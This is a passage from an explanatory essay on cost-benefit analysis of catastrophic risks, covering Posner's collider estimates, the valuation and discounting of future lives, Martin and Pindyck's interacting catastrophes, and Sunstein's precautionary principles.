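The table keeps Posner's benefits, costs and discount rate but varies the probability of disaster and the value of a life. For the probability, it uses Posner's figure, the main European bound and Brookhaven's tightest revised bound. Valuing a life at $2 million or $5 million, which is closer to what economists ordinarily use, multiplies Posner's estimate of the loss by 40 or 100.

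| Yearly probability | Life at $50,000 | Life at $2 million | Life at $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | −$80 million | −$20 billion | −$51 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | +$420 million | +$20 million | −$590 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | +$430 million | +$430 million | +$430 million |

With Posner's probability, the collider fails the cost-benefit test at every value of life, and at ordinary values the shortfall is far larger than anything the collider could have cost. With Brookhaven's tightest bound, it always passes. With the European bound, the result depends on the value assigned to a life. (Parson says that under the European bound and Posner's low value of life, the collider needs benefits of at least $190 million a year, but his cost figure implies about $200 million.) These bounds are only upper limits on the probability, so the collider could in fact pass at every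 value of life. The physicists disagreed about which probability was right, and the calculation can't settle that.

### Why Posner priced a life at $50,000

Posner accepts the usual estimates, which value a life in a rich country at a few million dollars, but proposes cutting that value about a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million. Parson calls this the book's strangest proposal.

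People pay less to remove a smaller risk even when the value of a life stays the same. If a life is worth $5 million, a person pays $5 to remove a risk of one in a million and 50 cents to remove a risk of one in 10 million. Posner would also lower the value of a life for the smaller risk, so that the same person pays only half a cent to remove it.

One of Posner's three reasons is that the studies behind the usual values do not cover risks this small. Parson replies that they could hardly do so, because the sums involved would be a few dollars or less. No study could detect amounts that small in a worker's wages. A lack of data for risks below one in a million is also no evidence that the value drops there.

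Posner also argues that people tend to ignore very small risks. Parson answers that people overestimate risks that are dreaded and unfamiliar. A strangelet disaster is both, so this evidence would support a higher value at least as well as a lower one.

Posner's last reason is an analogy with large risks. Someone who would take $5,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death would not take $2.5 million for a one-in-two chance, and might refuse any sum for certain death. The sum people demand for accepting a risk therefore stops being proportional to the risk when the risk is large, and Posner suggests that the same might happen when it is very small. Parson answers that the consistent theories of choice that explain the effect for large risks rule it out for very small ones. In those theories, the value of a life is constant for all risks below some level, typically about one in a thousand.

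Parson seems right on all three points, and a sharp threshold causes two more problems. If a life is valued at $2 million for risks above one in a million and $50,000 for risks below that, a person would pay about $2 to remove a risk just above the threshold but only about 5 cents to remove one just below it. The price of a life also depends on whether risk is counted by the year or by the decade. The collider's risk of 1 in 10 million a year is far below the threshold, but over ten years it adds up to one in a million.

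In Posner's defense, his low value for a life reduces the estimated loss and so weakens the case for his own conclusions. He used it only for the collider and the largest asteroids, and told readers that higher values would be reasonable. But the low value does not make the whole calculation cautious, because his probability may be far too high.

### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

For most catastrophes Posner had even less to go on than he had for the collider, so he turned the calculation around. Suppose that society spends $E$ a year against a risk that would cause a loss of $L$. Spending equals the expected loss if the yearly probability is

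$$p = \frac{E}{L}.$$

If the true probability seems much higher than this, society is probably spending too little. The method is useful because it only requires people to judge whether the probability is above a certain level, which they can sometimes do even when they can't estimate it.

Asteroids are the best case for Posner's method of dividing spending on a danger by the expected loss to get an implied probability. He put spending on asteroids at about $4 million a year. For a 10-kilometer asteroid that kills everyone, he again used a loss of $600 trillion, which gives an implied probability of 1 in 150 million a year. (Parson rounds this to 1 in 100 million.) The real rate of such strikes is close to this, so the spending looks roughly right.

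He then considers the impact of a two-kilometer asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people. Its yearly probability is about 1 in 250,000, which is above his threshold, so he values each life at $2 million. He does not double the deaths, because humanity would survive. The loss is $3 quadrillion, and the probability implied by current spending is about 1 in 750 million. The real probability is about 3,000 times higher, which suggests that society spends far too little on preventing such an impact.

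The two figures for the loss are inconsistent because the threshold makes killing a quarter of humanity cost five times as much as killing all of it. If Posner had used $5 million a life for the larger asteroid, the loss would have been $60 quadrillion and the implied probability 1 in 15 billion, so the spending would have looked much too low for that asteroid too.

The case for spending more on smaller asteroids does not depend on the threshold, however. Six billion deaths every 50 to 100 million years average 60 to 120 a year, while 1.5 billion deaths every 250,000 years average 6,000 a year. Most of the expected harm comes from a disaster that humanity would survive, and Parson thinks the same may be true of climate change and bioterrorism. Parson found the asteroid argument persuasive, and it led Posner to support two existing proposals for new telescopes.

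When Posner presented these numbers in Washington in March 2005, he blamed the neglect of asteroids partly on what he called "imagination cost". He said such hazards were "too weird for most people to take seriously", according to *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), a summary of the talk by its host, the think tank Resources for the Future. Reason magazine's skeptical report on the talk, *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, gives the implied probability for the smaller asteroid as 1 in 769 million. It compares this with strike odds of 1 in 50 to 100 million, which would make the gap about tenfold instead of 3,000-fold. But those odds are for the 10-kilometer asteroid, so either Posner or the reporter seems to have mixed up the two cases.

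Posner's other uses of the method are shakier. For bioterrorism, he supposed an attack that kills 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million, for a total of $700 trillion, and raised this to $1 quadrillion to include suffering and other harm. Federal spending of $2 billion a year then implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true probability was much higher but did not give a figure. Parson guessed it was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

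The reporter for Reason objected that Posner had counted only spending aimed directly at the danger. Intelligence work, military operations, biotechnology and better communications also protect people from an attack, and the reporter guessed that including them would imply a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. With Posner's loss figure, that range corresponds to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year of relevant spending. The top of the spending range is hard to believe, and most of the money would have been spent anyway for other reasons. Still, the objection exposes a weakness in the method, which needs a total for $E$ when there is no obvious way to decide which spending to include.

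For climate change, Posner considered a permanent 20 percent cut in American output. With national income of $10 trillion and a discount rate of 3 percent, the loss is about $67 trillion. Spending of $1.7 billion therefore implies a probability of 1 in 39,000, but Parson found that Posner's book gives 1 in 388,000 because of an arithmetic error, and the wrong figure was still in the 2005 talk. Posner had also left out about $3 billion a year for energy technology. Including it and moving the disaster a few decades into the future raises the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000 a year. Parson thought the true probability was between 1 in 1,000 and several percent over the century, a range that includes 1 in 10,000 a year. After the corrections, spending might be about right, or might need to rise as much as tenfold.

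For the collider, the method implies a probability of almost zero. Posner says that no money was spent on reducing the risk, which makes the implied probability zero. Parson allows up to $1 million a year for the safety reports and perhaps a short delay, which gives 1 in 600 million. But the obvious choice was whether to run the collider, and spending money was never the main way to make it safer.

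### Learned Hand's formula and Parson's proof

The inverse method comes from a rule about negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose cost, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by the loss it would cause, $L$, or $B < PL$.

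Hand did not make clear whether his rule compared totals or small changes. In 1972 Posner showed that the rule leads people to take the right amount of care if it compares small changes. Under that version, a person should keep spending on care until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Posner's inverse method uses the same quantities but compares totals. Parson shows that comparing totals finds the best level of spending only in a special case.

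Let $P(E)$ be the probability of disaster when yearly spending on prevention is $E$. Society wants to minimize the sum of the spending and the expected loss, $E + P(E)L$. At the minimum, one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so

$$-P'(E)\,L = 1.$$

Now suppose that $P(E) = kE^{-a}$. The number $a$ is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the probability falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The derivative is $P'(E) = -aP(E)/E$, and putting this into the condition gives

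$$\frac{E}{L} = a\,P(E).$$

The inverse method treats $E/L$ as the probability of catastrophe at which spending $E$ would be optimal. This is correct only if $a = 1$ (unit elasticity). If $a = 0.1$, optimal spending is a tenth of the remaining expected loss, so a government that already spends the right amount will appear to spend only a tenth of what it should.

The error can be even larger outside this formula. If no known measure reduces a risk, the best amount to spend on prevention is zero, however terrible the disaster. If a cheap measure eliminates the risk, the best amount is only the price of that measure. Readers can't identify either case from Posner's figures, because he gives one probability for each risk and doesn't say how it would change with more effort.

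Parson is fairly forgiving about this because Posner uses the method only to compare numbers that are far apart. For the smaller asteroid, for example, the expected loss is $3 quadrillion divided by 250,000, or $12 billion a year. Even if $a$ were only 0.01, so that doubling the budget reduced the risk by less than 1 percent, the best spending would still be more than $100 million a year, compared with an actual $4 million. Parson's corrections to the climate change numbers eliminate any such margin there. The method also doesn't determine what to spend the money on. Posner's main proposals are a tax on emissions for climate change and restrictions on science and civil liberties for bioterrorism, and he argues for them on other grounds.

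### Are rough numbers better than none?

Many of Posner's critics objected more to his using figures at all than to the particular figures. Slate's *Risky Business*, a review of the book, reports that Posner himself calls both the $600 trillion and the 1 in 10 million "arbitrary". In *Invading the Moon*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2004) was disturbed that Posner knew how arbitrary it was to price very unlikely disasters, yet offered elementary cost-benefit methods as a serious way to settle questions of international politics.

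Lisa Heinzerling, who co-wrote *Priceless*, used Posner's concessions to argue against cost-benefit analysis as a whole in her review, *The Accidental Environmentalist*. In her summary, reprinted in the Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), Posner concedes that the probabilities are unknowable, that the benefits are incalculable and that people disagree about how much the future matters, yet he goes on calculating. Heinzerling thought the book could be split into a very fine one on catastrophes and the limits of economic method and a very disappointing one that clings to the method. She added that the limits he describes apply just as well to radioactive waste, toxic chemicals and ordinary pollution, where he doesn't accept them as reasons to give up cost-benefit analysis.

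Her objection fits the collider calculation well. The uncertainty in the inputs is many times larger than the result of minus $100 million, but a reader who saw only that total would not see the uncertainty and could mistake the number for a finding.

Posner answers that doing without cost-benefit analysis would be worse. Protection against catastrophe is often very expensive, and he thinks it would be mad to pay for it without trying to estimate what it costs and what it achieves. Sunstein quotes him as calling the analysis "an indispensable step in rational decision making", though Posner doesn't claim that it should settle the matter alone. Sunstein offers a similar, qualified defense, arguing that the analysis can help show which risks are serious even when it gives no definite answer.

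This is a good reason to attempt the calculation, but not to trust the total. Parson thought the numbers too malleable to settle the collider question, but he credited the exercise with making people ask what such a machine is good for and affirming that the public has a say when science puts it at risk. He expected the decision to reflect deeper disagreements about prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, with any precise balance of costs and benefits probably drawn up afterwards to justify it. The exercise also shows which disagreements matter. In the table above, the collider fails the cost-benefit test if the risk is 1 in 10 million and passes if it is 1 in 500 billion, whatever plausible value is placed on a life. This suggests that a government should put its effort into the physics.

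Posner did not always hold to his own defense. He thought no probability could be assigned to abrupt climate change, so he could not calculate an expected loss. His case for acting on it rests largely on keeping options open, though he also uses the inverse calculation to support it. In March 2005 he was still applying the inverse method to bioterrorism. That December, in an online discussion for the *Washington Post*, a reader who thought he was more likely to be killed by a car than by a terrorist attack asked whether the government should ban cars. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, took Posner's reply to mean that he now thought probabilities were no use under radical uncertainty. If Healy was right, Posner had come close to Heinzerling's position, at least on terrorism.

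### More than one catastrophe at a time

Even with perfect numbers, Posner's procedure has a gap, because he prices each catastrophe separately. Other writers, such as Shulman and Thornley, have kept his general conclusion, arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. But a government that accepts such arguments has to pay for measures against several catastrophes out of one economy. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that a society may do best not to avert some catastrophes, even when averting each one on its own would be worth more than it costs.

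Their simplest example has two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, meaning everything that people consume. Consumption is 1 today, so it will be 1/2 after one catastrophe and 1/4 after both. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later. An extra dollar matters more to people when they are poorer, which the example captures by measuring welfare as

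$$V = -\left(\frac{1}{C_{\text{now}}} + \frac{1}{C_{\text{later}}}\right).$$

A number closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

While society faces both catastrophes, it would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to prevent either one. Preventing each costs 35 percent, so separate cost-benefit analyses would favor preventing both. But preventing both is worth only 60 percent in total, not 80. Once society has prevented one, the future looks less poor, and preventing the other is worth only a third of what people still consume. That is less than the 35 percent cost, so the best policy is to prevent only one.

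The example also shows that preventing a catastrophe is worth more when there are other threats. Society would pay at most 33 percent to prevent one of the two catastrophes if it were the only threat, but up to 40 percent if the other also existed. An analysis that treats a catastrophe as the only danger can therefore undervalue or overvalue protection against it.

In the fuller model, catastrophes arrive at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck sum up the result as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let $w$ be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and $\tau$ the share that prevention actually costs. Let $\eta$, which is above 1, measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. They convert both shares into welfare terms:

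$$B = (1-w)^{1-\eta} - 1, \qquad K = (1-\tau)^{1-\eta} - 1.$$

If society is already going to prevent catastrophe 1, it should also prevent catastrophe 2 only if

$$\frac{B_2}{K_2} > 1 + B_1.$$

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only a benefit-cost ratio above 1. Suppose that $\eta = 3$, that society would give up 60 percent of consumption to prevent the first catastrophe and 20 percent to prevent the second, and that preventing the second costs 10 percent. Considered alone, the second seems worth preventing, since doing so costs half of what society would give up. But $B_1$ is 5.25, so the ratio would have to exceed 6.25, and it is only about 2.4. Once the first catastrophe has been prevented, preventing the second is worth 4.3 percent of remaining consumption, less than half its cost.

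Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list is not a safe rule either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which averting the first has by far the largest margin of benefit over cost. If society can prevent only one, it should prevent the first, but if it can prevent more than one, the best policy is to prevent the other two and leave the first.

This matters for programs that take up a noticeable share of output, such as deep cuts in greenhouse gases, and for long lists of smaller ones. It does not affect asteroid telescopes, whose cost is negligible next to the world economy. If preventing each of a large number of catastrophes is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent only 17 of them when $\eta$ is 2, and only 6 when $\eta$ is 4.

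The model does not extend to Posner's worst cases, because each of its catastrophes takes away only part of people's consumption. In the two-catastrophe example, a disaster that reduced consumption to zero would make welfare minus infinity, so preventing it would be worth any sacrifice short of all consumption. Posner avoided that result by giving extinction a finite price, but he arrived at that price, $600 trillion, by counting exactly one future life for each person alive.

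## Discounting future lives

If humanity would otherwise last for thousands of years, extinction would prevent far more lives than the one per living person that Posner counted. How much those lives add to the loss depends mostly on the discount rate. A loss of $L$ that comes $t$ years from now has a present value of

$$PV = \frac{L}{(1+r)^t},$$

where $r$ is the yearly discount rate. Anyone who invests that smaller sum today at the rate $r$ will have $L$ when the time comes. At 3 percent, a death in 200 years counts for about 1/370 of a death today. At 7 percent, a death in only 100 years counts for less than 1/800. The table gives the number of future deaths that count as much as one death now.

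| Years from now | At 2 percent | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 29 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 19 | 870 |
| 200 | 52 | 370 | 750,000 |

Samida and Weisbach, who defend discounting, admit that its power over long periods can astonish even people who know it well. They add that it is easy to construct cases in which saving one life today means letting most of the world die later. Ackerman and Heinzerling had published such a case, which Viscusi (2007) quotes. At 5 percent, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. (They come to about a fortieth of a death.)

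The choice of discount rate makes little difference to the expected loss from a collider accident within ten years. Ten equal yearly losses have a present value of 8.5 yearly losses at 3 percent and 7.0 at 7 percent. The bounds on the yearly probability of an accident vary far more, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion across both versions of the Brookhaven report, a factor of 10 million.

The discount rate matters a great deal for dangers decades away. Posner's figure of $67 trillion for abrupt climate change assumes that the cut in American output begins at once. If the cut begins 50 years from now, the figure drops to about $15 trillion at 3 percent and to just under $1 trillion at 7 percent.

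Posner regarded the trade-off between present and future as the deepest conceptual problem in climate policy, but Parson complains that Posner avoided it completely in his analysis. Posner's book does sketch a few alternatives to ordinary discounting, but Parson found them thinly developed, and Posner used a conventional 3 percent discount rate instead.

### What goes into a discount rate

Some economists base the discount rate on what investments earn. Others derive it from ethical judgments about what one generation owes the next, and usually arrive at a lower rate. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, point out that the first approach needs an ethical defense too. Market returns alone do not establish how people should treat their descendants.

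A formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey helps to separate the ethics from the economics:

$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

The first term, $\delta$, is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, and choosing it is an ethical decision. In the second term, $g$ is a forecast of the growth rate of consumption per person. As in Martin and Pindyck's model, $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If future people will be richer, a dollar will do less for them than for people now. Economists can estimate $\eta$ from how people save and take risks, but using it to compare generations also involves an ethical judgment about inequality.

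Plausible inputs give very different discount rates. The Stern Review, a British government report of 2006 on climate change, set $\delta$ at 0.1 percent to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. With $\eta$ at 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, its rate was 1.4 percent. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for $\delta$ and 2 for $\eta$, which gives 5.5 percent if growth is 2 percent. A loss a century from now counts for about a quarter of its size at Stern's rate and less than 1/200 at Nordhaus's.

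Both rates assume steady growth, but a catastrophe might leave people poorer than they are now. In that case $g$ would be negative, and an extra dollar would be worth more to them than to us. A government that uses a rate based on steady growth to value protection against a collapse therefore assumes that the collapse won't happen.

### Discounting money and discounting lives

Nearly everyone accepts discounting money, but the legal debate of the 2000s was about discounting lives. It started largely with the law professor Richard Revesz. His paper *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives* (1999) separated two problems that other writers had treated as one.

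The first is a latent harm. Someone who drinks arsenic in water today may die of cancer decades later. An agency valuing this harm compares two times in one person's life, and people generally mind a distant risk less than an immediate one. Sunstein and Rowell cite a study by Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi that put this preference at about 2 percent a year. On Revesz's argument, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was wrong to count future arsenic deaths at full value, but applying the market rate would also have been wrong. A person can invest $100 at 3.5 percent and have about $200 in twenty years, but cannot invest years of life for a similar return.

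Harm to future generations is different because it falls on people who don't yet exist and have expressed no preference about waiting. According to Sunstein and Rowell's summary, Revesz found no good reason why the death of a ten-year-old in 2040 should count for less than that of a ten-year-old today.

Sunstein and Rowell thought both sides had missed that agencies discount money rather than lives, because they convert risks into money before discounting. To keep future generations out of the argument, they imagined a "Last Generation" with no successors. If its regulators ask what people will pay now to avoid a cancer risk in twenty years, the answer already includes whatever discount people apply to their own futures, so the agency has nothing left to discount. If they ask what people will pay in twenty years to avoid a risk they face then, the answer is a sum of future money, which the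 agency should discount like any other. They argued that anyone who dislikes the result should object to valuing risks by willingness to pay.

This seems right for people now alive, but agencies can easily miss one consequence. Richer people pay more for safety, so the future sum should be larger than today's as incomes grow. If the value of a statistical life grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the growth offsets most of the discount, and a death in a century counts for about 38 percent of a death today instead of 5 percent. If the value of a life rises exactly in line with income and $\eta$ is 1, growth drops out of Ramsey's formula and the only discount left is $\delta$. Revesz had criticized official practice for ignoring economic growth. Ben Trachtenberg later made two related arguments against discounting future lives: medical costs rise faster than other prices,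 and lives in rich countries improve over time.

Extinction is much harder to fit into Sunstein and Rowell's account. People who will never exist have no willingness to pay, so there is no sum of money to discount. The $50,000 that Posner assigns to each unborn person is an ethical judgment expressed in dollars, since it can't have come from any market.

### Can the living compensate their descendants?

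Sunstein and Rowell accept that cost-benefit analysis with discounting can lead one generation to wrong the next. They deny that refusing to discount is the remedy, partly because of a paradox that Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described in 1983. Suppose that $100 million saves 100 lives. If an agency invests the money at 3 percent for a year, it can save 103. If it discounts money but not lives, waiting another year always looks better, so it never saves anyone. Revesz replied that environmental problems can get much worse or become irreversible while the agency waits. His reply is even stronger for extinction, since a disaster during the delay would leave nobody to save.

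Another defense of discounting is that it protects future generations from bad investments. If a regulation returns 1 percent and other investments return 5 percent, future generations would be better off with the other investments, but only if someone makes those investments and saves the proceeds for them. Sunstein and Rowell concede that the present generation might spend the money instead.

Kysar (2007) says economists fold every reason for a decision, including the needs of future generations, into a single calculation and rely on later payments to correct any remaining unfairness. The law professors Eric Posner, Richard Posner's son, and David Weisbach took a position of this kind in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice*. In *Climate Justice*, Farber (2012) reports their admission that relying solely on discounted cost-benefit analysis "can result in serious injustice to the future",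 which they proposed to address through more saving and investment. Farber argues that, when discussing aid to poor countries, they reject a useful policy because a better one might exist, without showing that anyone would adopt the better one. The same objection applies to their proposal to save for future generations, because no government has set up such a program.

Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007), in *Law and Economics for a Warming World*, note that more than half of the carbon dioxide emitted in 2007 would still be in the air in 2107. They also cite an estimate that the seas would rise for another 300 years even if emissions immediately returned to preindustrial levels. At a 3 percent discount rate, damage 300 years away counts for about 1/7,100 of its size, and a fund to pay for it would have to survive for three centuries. Such a fund could at least compensate people harmed by climate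 change, but extinction would leave no one to compensate, so the case for leaving fairness to later payments fails there.

Economists have also suggested that family ties and markets largely protect the interests of future generations. Cowen (2007) sets out the argument that parents care about their children, who will care about theirs, and that markets in durable assets link the generations. A landowner who wants a good price has reason to look after the soil. But nobody can sell the survival of humanity, so no one has a similar financial reason to protect it.

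### Who should choose the rate?

If markets can't settle the question, an agency might survey the public, but the answers depend on the wording. In one survey that Sunstein and Rowell discuss, people were indifferent between saving one life today and saving 45 lives in a hundred years, which implies a discount rate of nearly 4 percent. In another, most people thought one death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad, which implies a rate of zero. Even consistent answers would come only from people alive now, and the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen had already objected that an appeal to democracy proves nothing when the people affected have no vote.

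Scholars disagreed less about the moral status of future people than their arguments about discounting suggest. Introducing a 2007 symposium on the subject, Weisbach and Sunstein wrote that most analysts think future generations should count, and most likely count equally (quoted in Crespi 2011). Eric Posner's contribution, *Agencies Should Ignore Distant-Future Generations*, dealt with who should take those generations into account. Keeping regulators out of the decision leaves it to elected politicians, who are not accountable to future people either.

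### Uncertain rates and official rates

The economist Martin Weitzman offered a way to give the distant future more weight without giving up discounting. He argued that if nobody knows the right discount rate, the effective rate should fall over time. Suppose the right rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent forever, with equal probability. An analyst should average the weights that the two rates give to a future loss, rather than average the rates themselves and discount everything at 4 percent.

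| Years from now | Weight at 1 percent | Weight at 7 percent | Average weight | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5 percent |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7 percent |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.4 percent |

Suppose the correct discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, and the weight given to a future loss is the average of the two cases. After a century, the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing to that average, so the equivalent single rate falls over time toward the lowest rate that anyone considers possible. A loss in 200 years would get a weight of about 0.068, compared with 0.0004 at a flat 4 percent, which is about 170 times less.

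Christian Gollier, another economist, noticed that the argument also seems to work in reverse. If an analyst averages what a dollar invested today will grow to at each of the two interest rates, the 7 percent case dominates and the equivalent rate rises over time. He and Weitzman later agreed that the rate should fall once the calculation accounts for how rich people will be in each case. Britain's Treasury had adopted a falling schedule in 2003, which starts at 3.5 percent and reaches 1 percent for effects more than 300 years away.

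American practice has been less settled. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) advised agencies to use a discount rate of 10 percent in the 1980s and 7 percent from 1992. In 2003 it asked them for results at both 3 and 7 percent. The 7 percent rate approximates what private capital earns before tax, and the 3 percent rate approximates what savers earn on government bonds. Agencies did not have to follow this advice, and the EPA at different times used 10 percent for locomotive emissions, 7 percent for drinking water and 3 percent for lead paint. A federal appeals court held in 1991 that an agency that discounts its costs must also discount its benefits.

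The 2003 guidance also let agencies use lower rates for effects on future generations. Viscusi objected in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that special rates for later generations produce inconsistencies, just as refusing to discount does. OMB cut the standard rate to 2 percent in 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew that revision in 2025 and restored the 2003 guidance. If a life is valued at $8 million, saving one a century from now is worth about $1.1 million today at 2 percent, $416,000 at 3 percent and $9,200 at 7 percent.

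### Counting future generations in full

Posner's doubling of the death toll is close to what ordinary discounting would give, although it looks arbitrary. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued forever and an analyst discounted future births at 2.2 percent a year, the total would be about six billion, the number Posner added. At 0.1 percent, it would be 130 billion.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing extinction has a high expected value even when the risk is tiny, because it preserves all future human lives. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of an asteroid defense. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, he assumed the defense would work half the time. The Lifeboat Foundation, which he advised, reports his result as about $2.50 per year of life saved.

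It takes only a few inputs to reach a figure like that. Suppose that a $20 billion defense halves a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by asteroid this century. Suppose also that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with ten billion people alive at any time, or $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ years of life. Then

$$\frac{\$20 \text{ billion}}{0.5 \times 10^{-6} \times 1.6 \times 10^{16}} = \$2.50.$$

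Matheny's estimate of $2.50 per year of life depends almost entirely on not discounting future lives. The program's cost is a smaller concern. AI Impacts suggests $250 million a year for search and deflection, or $25 billion over a century. At a 3 percent discount rate, an endless future with ten billion people alive is worth only 33 years of their lives, and the cost per year of life rises to about $120,000. That is roughly break-even, since valuing a life with forty years left at $5 million comes to $125,000 a year. At 0.1 percent, the cost is about $4,000. Weitzman's argument favors Matheny, because if there is even a 1 percent chance that the right rate is zero, the average weight of a future year never drops below 1/100, and the cost can't exceed $250.

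Matheny also argued that the case for asteroid defense did not depend on counting future generations. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes him as writing that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. Impacts by 10-kilometer asteroids can't account for that sum at the usual odds, since the 60 to 120 expected deaths a year are worth at most $600 million at $5 million each. The larger sum requires either a much higher probability or the inclusion of smaller, more frequent impacts, for which Posner's own case for more spending was strongest.

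The same article cites the writer Bryan Walsh, who valued all present and future lives at Posner's price of $50,000 each. The loss came to $150 quintillion, which implies three quadrillion people. Walsh concluded that spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike would make economic sense. That is more than nine times the value of the world economy, and the article calls it preposterous. Part of the problem is that $750 trillion implies a strike every 200,000 years. The figure would fall to $1.5 trillion, still an enormous amount to spend on asteroids, if a strike came once every 100 million years.

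Walsh's count would also reverse the most favorable result for RHIC. Under Brookhaven's tightest bound, 1 in 500 billion a year, the collider passed Posner's test at every value of life considered earlier. With a loss of $150 quintillion, the expected loss under the same bound could be as high as $300 million a year, more than Posner's guess at what the research is worth.

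## Rules for worst cases

Pricing and discounting a possible loss helps an analyst only if its probability is also known, and physicists could give only upper limits on the probability of a strangelet disaster. Several writers therefore looked for rules for governments that know how bad an outcome could be but not how likely it is. Posner kept cost-benefit analysis and treated precaution as a kind of risk aversion within it. Sunstein set out his two narrower precautionary principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006).

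### Paying to keep a choice open

Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible loss of unknown size, timing and likelihood should spend something now so that they can still prevent it later. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) takes the idea from finance. An investor may buy land with gold under it even though the gold would cost more to mine than it is worth today. She can start mining if costs fall, and if they don't, she loses only what she paid for the land. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until more is known.

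A two-period example shows how the principle works. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a loss of 100 in the second period. Full protection costs 30. A government can buy it in the first period, or it can spend 4 on preparations and decide in the second whether to buy it. Without the preparations, it cannot buy protection in the second period. Between the two periods, scientists find out whether the danger is real.

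| Policy | Cost now | Expected cost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10% of 100 = 10 | 10 |
| Protect fully now | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Prepare, then decide | 4 | 10% of 30 = 3 | 7 |

A government that compared only the first two policies would do nothing. Preparing is better than either. If $p$ is the probability of the danger, $L$ the loss and $K$ the cost of protection, the most that the government should pay for the preparations is

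$$p(L-K) = 0.1 \times (100-30) = 7.$$

The result depends on scientists learning something in time. If they learn nothing, the government will face the same choice in the second period, 30 against an expected 10. It will turn down protection again, and the preparations will have been wasted. The result also depends on irreversibility. If protection were available later without preparation, the government would lose nothing by waiting.

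Sunstein calls the two attitudes "act, then learn" and "wait and learn", and thinks that option value fits climate change best. When he wrote, projections of warming by 2100 ranged from 1.8 to 4.0°C, and the damage was uncertain even at a given temperature. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late to prevent the damage. However, Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer had calculated in 2000 that delaying emissions cuts for ten years would cost very little. Posner's case for acting on abrupt climate change relied on the same idea of keeping options open.

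Delaying a collider is the obvious way to keep the choice open. By Posner's figures, postponing RHIC's ten years of research by a year would have cost about $62 million. If another year of physics research could have shown whether the collider was dangerous, the delay would have removed an expected loss that Posner put at $510 million. Under the main European bound, however, the expected loss at his value for a life is at most about $10 million, so the delay would have cost more than it saved. Kent's proposal for more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments would also keep the choice open, and its value likewise depends on the probability of catastrophe.

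In its 2003 instructions on regulation, which are back in force, the White House also tells agencies that lack data to consider deferring a decision until they have studied the matter further. Delay avoids the danger of an experiment, but not a danger that a regulation would reduce. The advice to wait therefore favors whatever happens when officials do nothing.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

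Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since someone who plays tennis instead of working this afternoon will never get the afternoon back. He thinks environmentalists use the word in one of two narrower senses. One is the loss of flexibility that option value measures. The other is the loss of something different in kind from what money can replace, such as an animal species. He does not mean that a species is infinitely valuable. People do put prices on such losses, and federal courts require agencies to count the value people place on the mere existence of natural resources they never use. The second sense calls for a certain way of thinking about a loss but doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it.

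Human extinction is irreversible in both senses. Posner's price of $50,000 for each unborn person leaves out the second, that the loss is different in kind. But a government could agree that it is different in kind and still not know whether to accept a risk of one in a million or one in a billion.

Sunstein limits the principle mainly because precautions can also be irreversible. If a government makes power companies scrap their coal plants and warming turns out to be mild, nobody can recover the money. If it delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the oil is not available when people would have used it. Option value supports holding back on the precaution as well as on the risky activity. The best policy may be a small first step that a government can expand or abandon.

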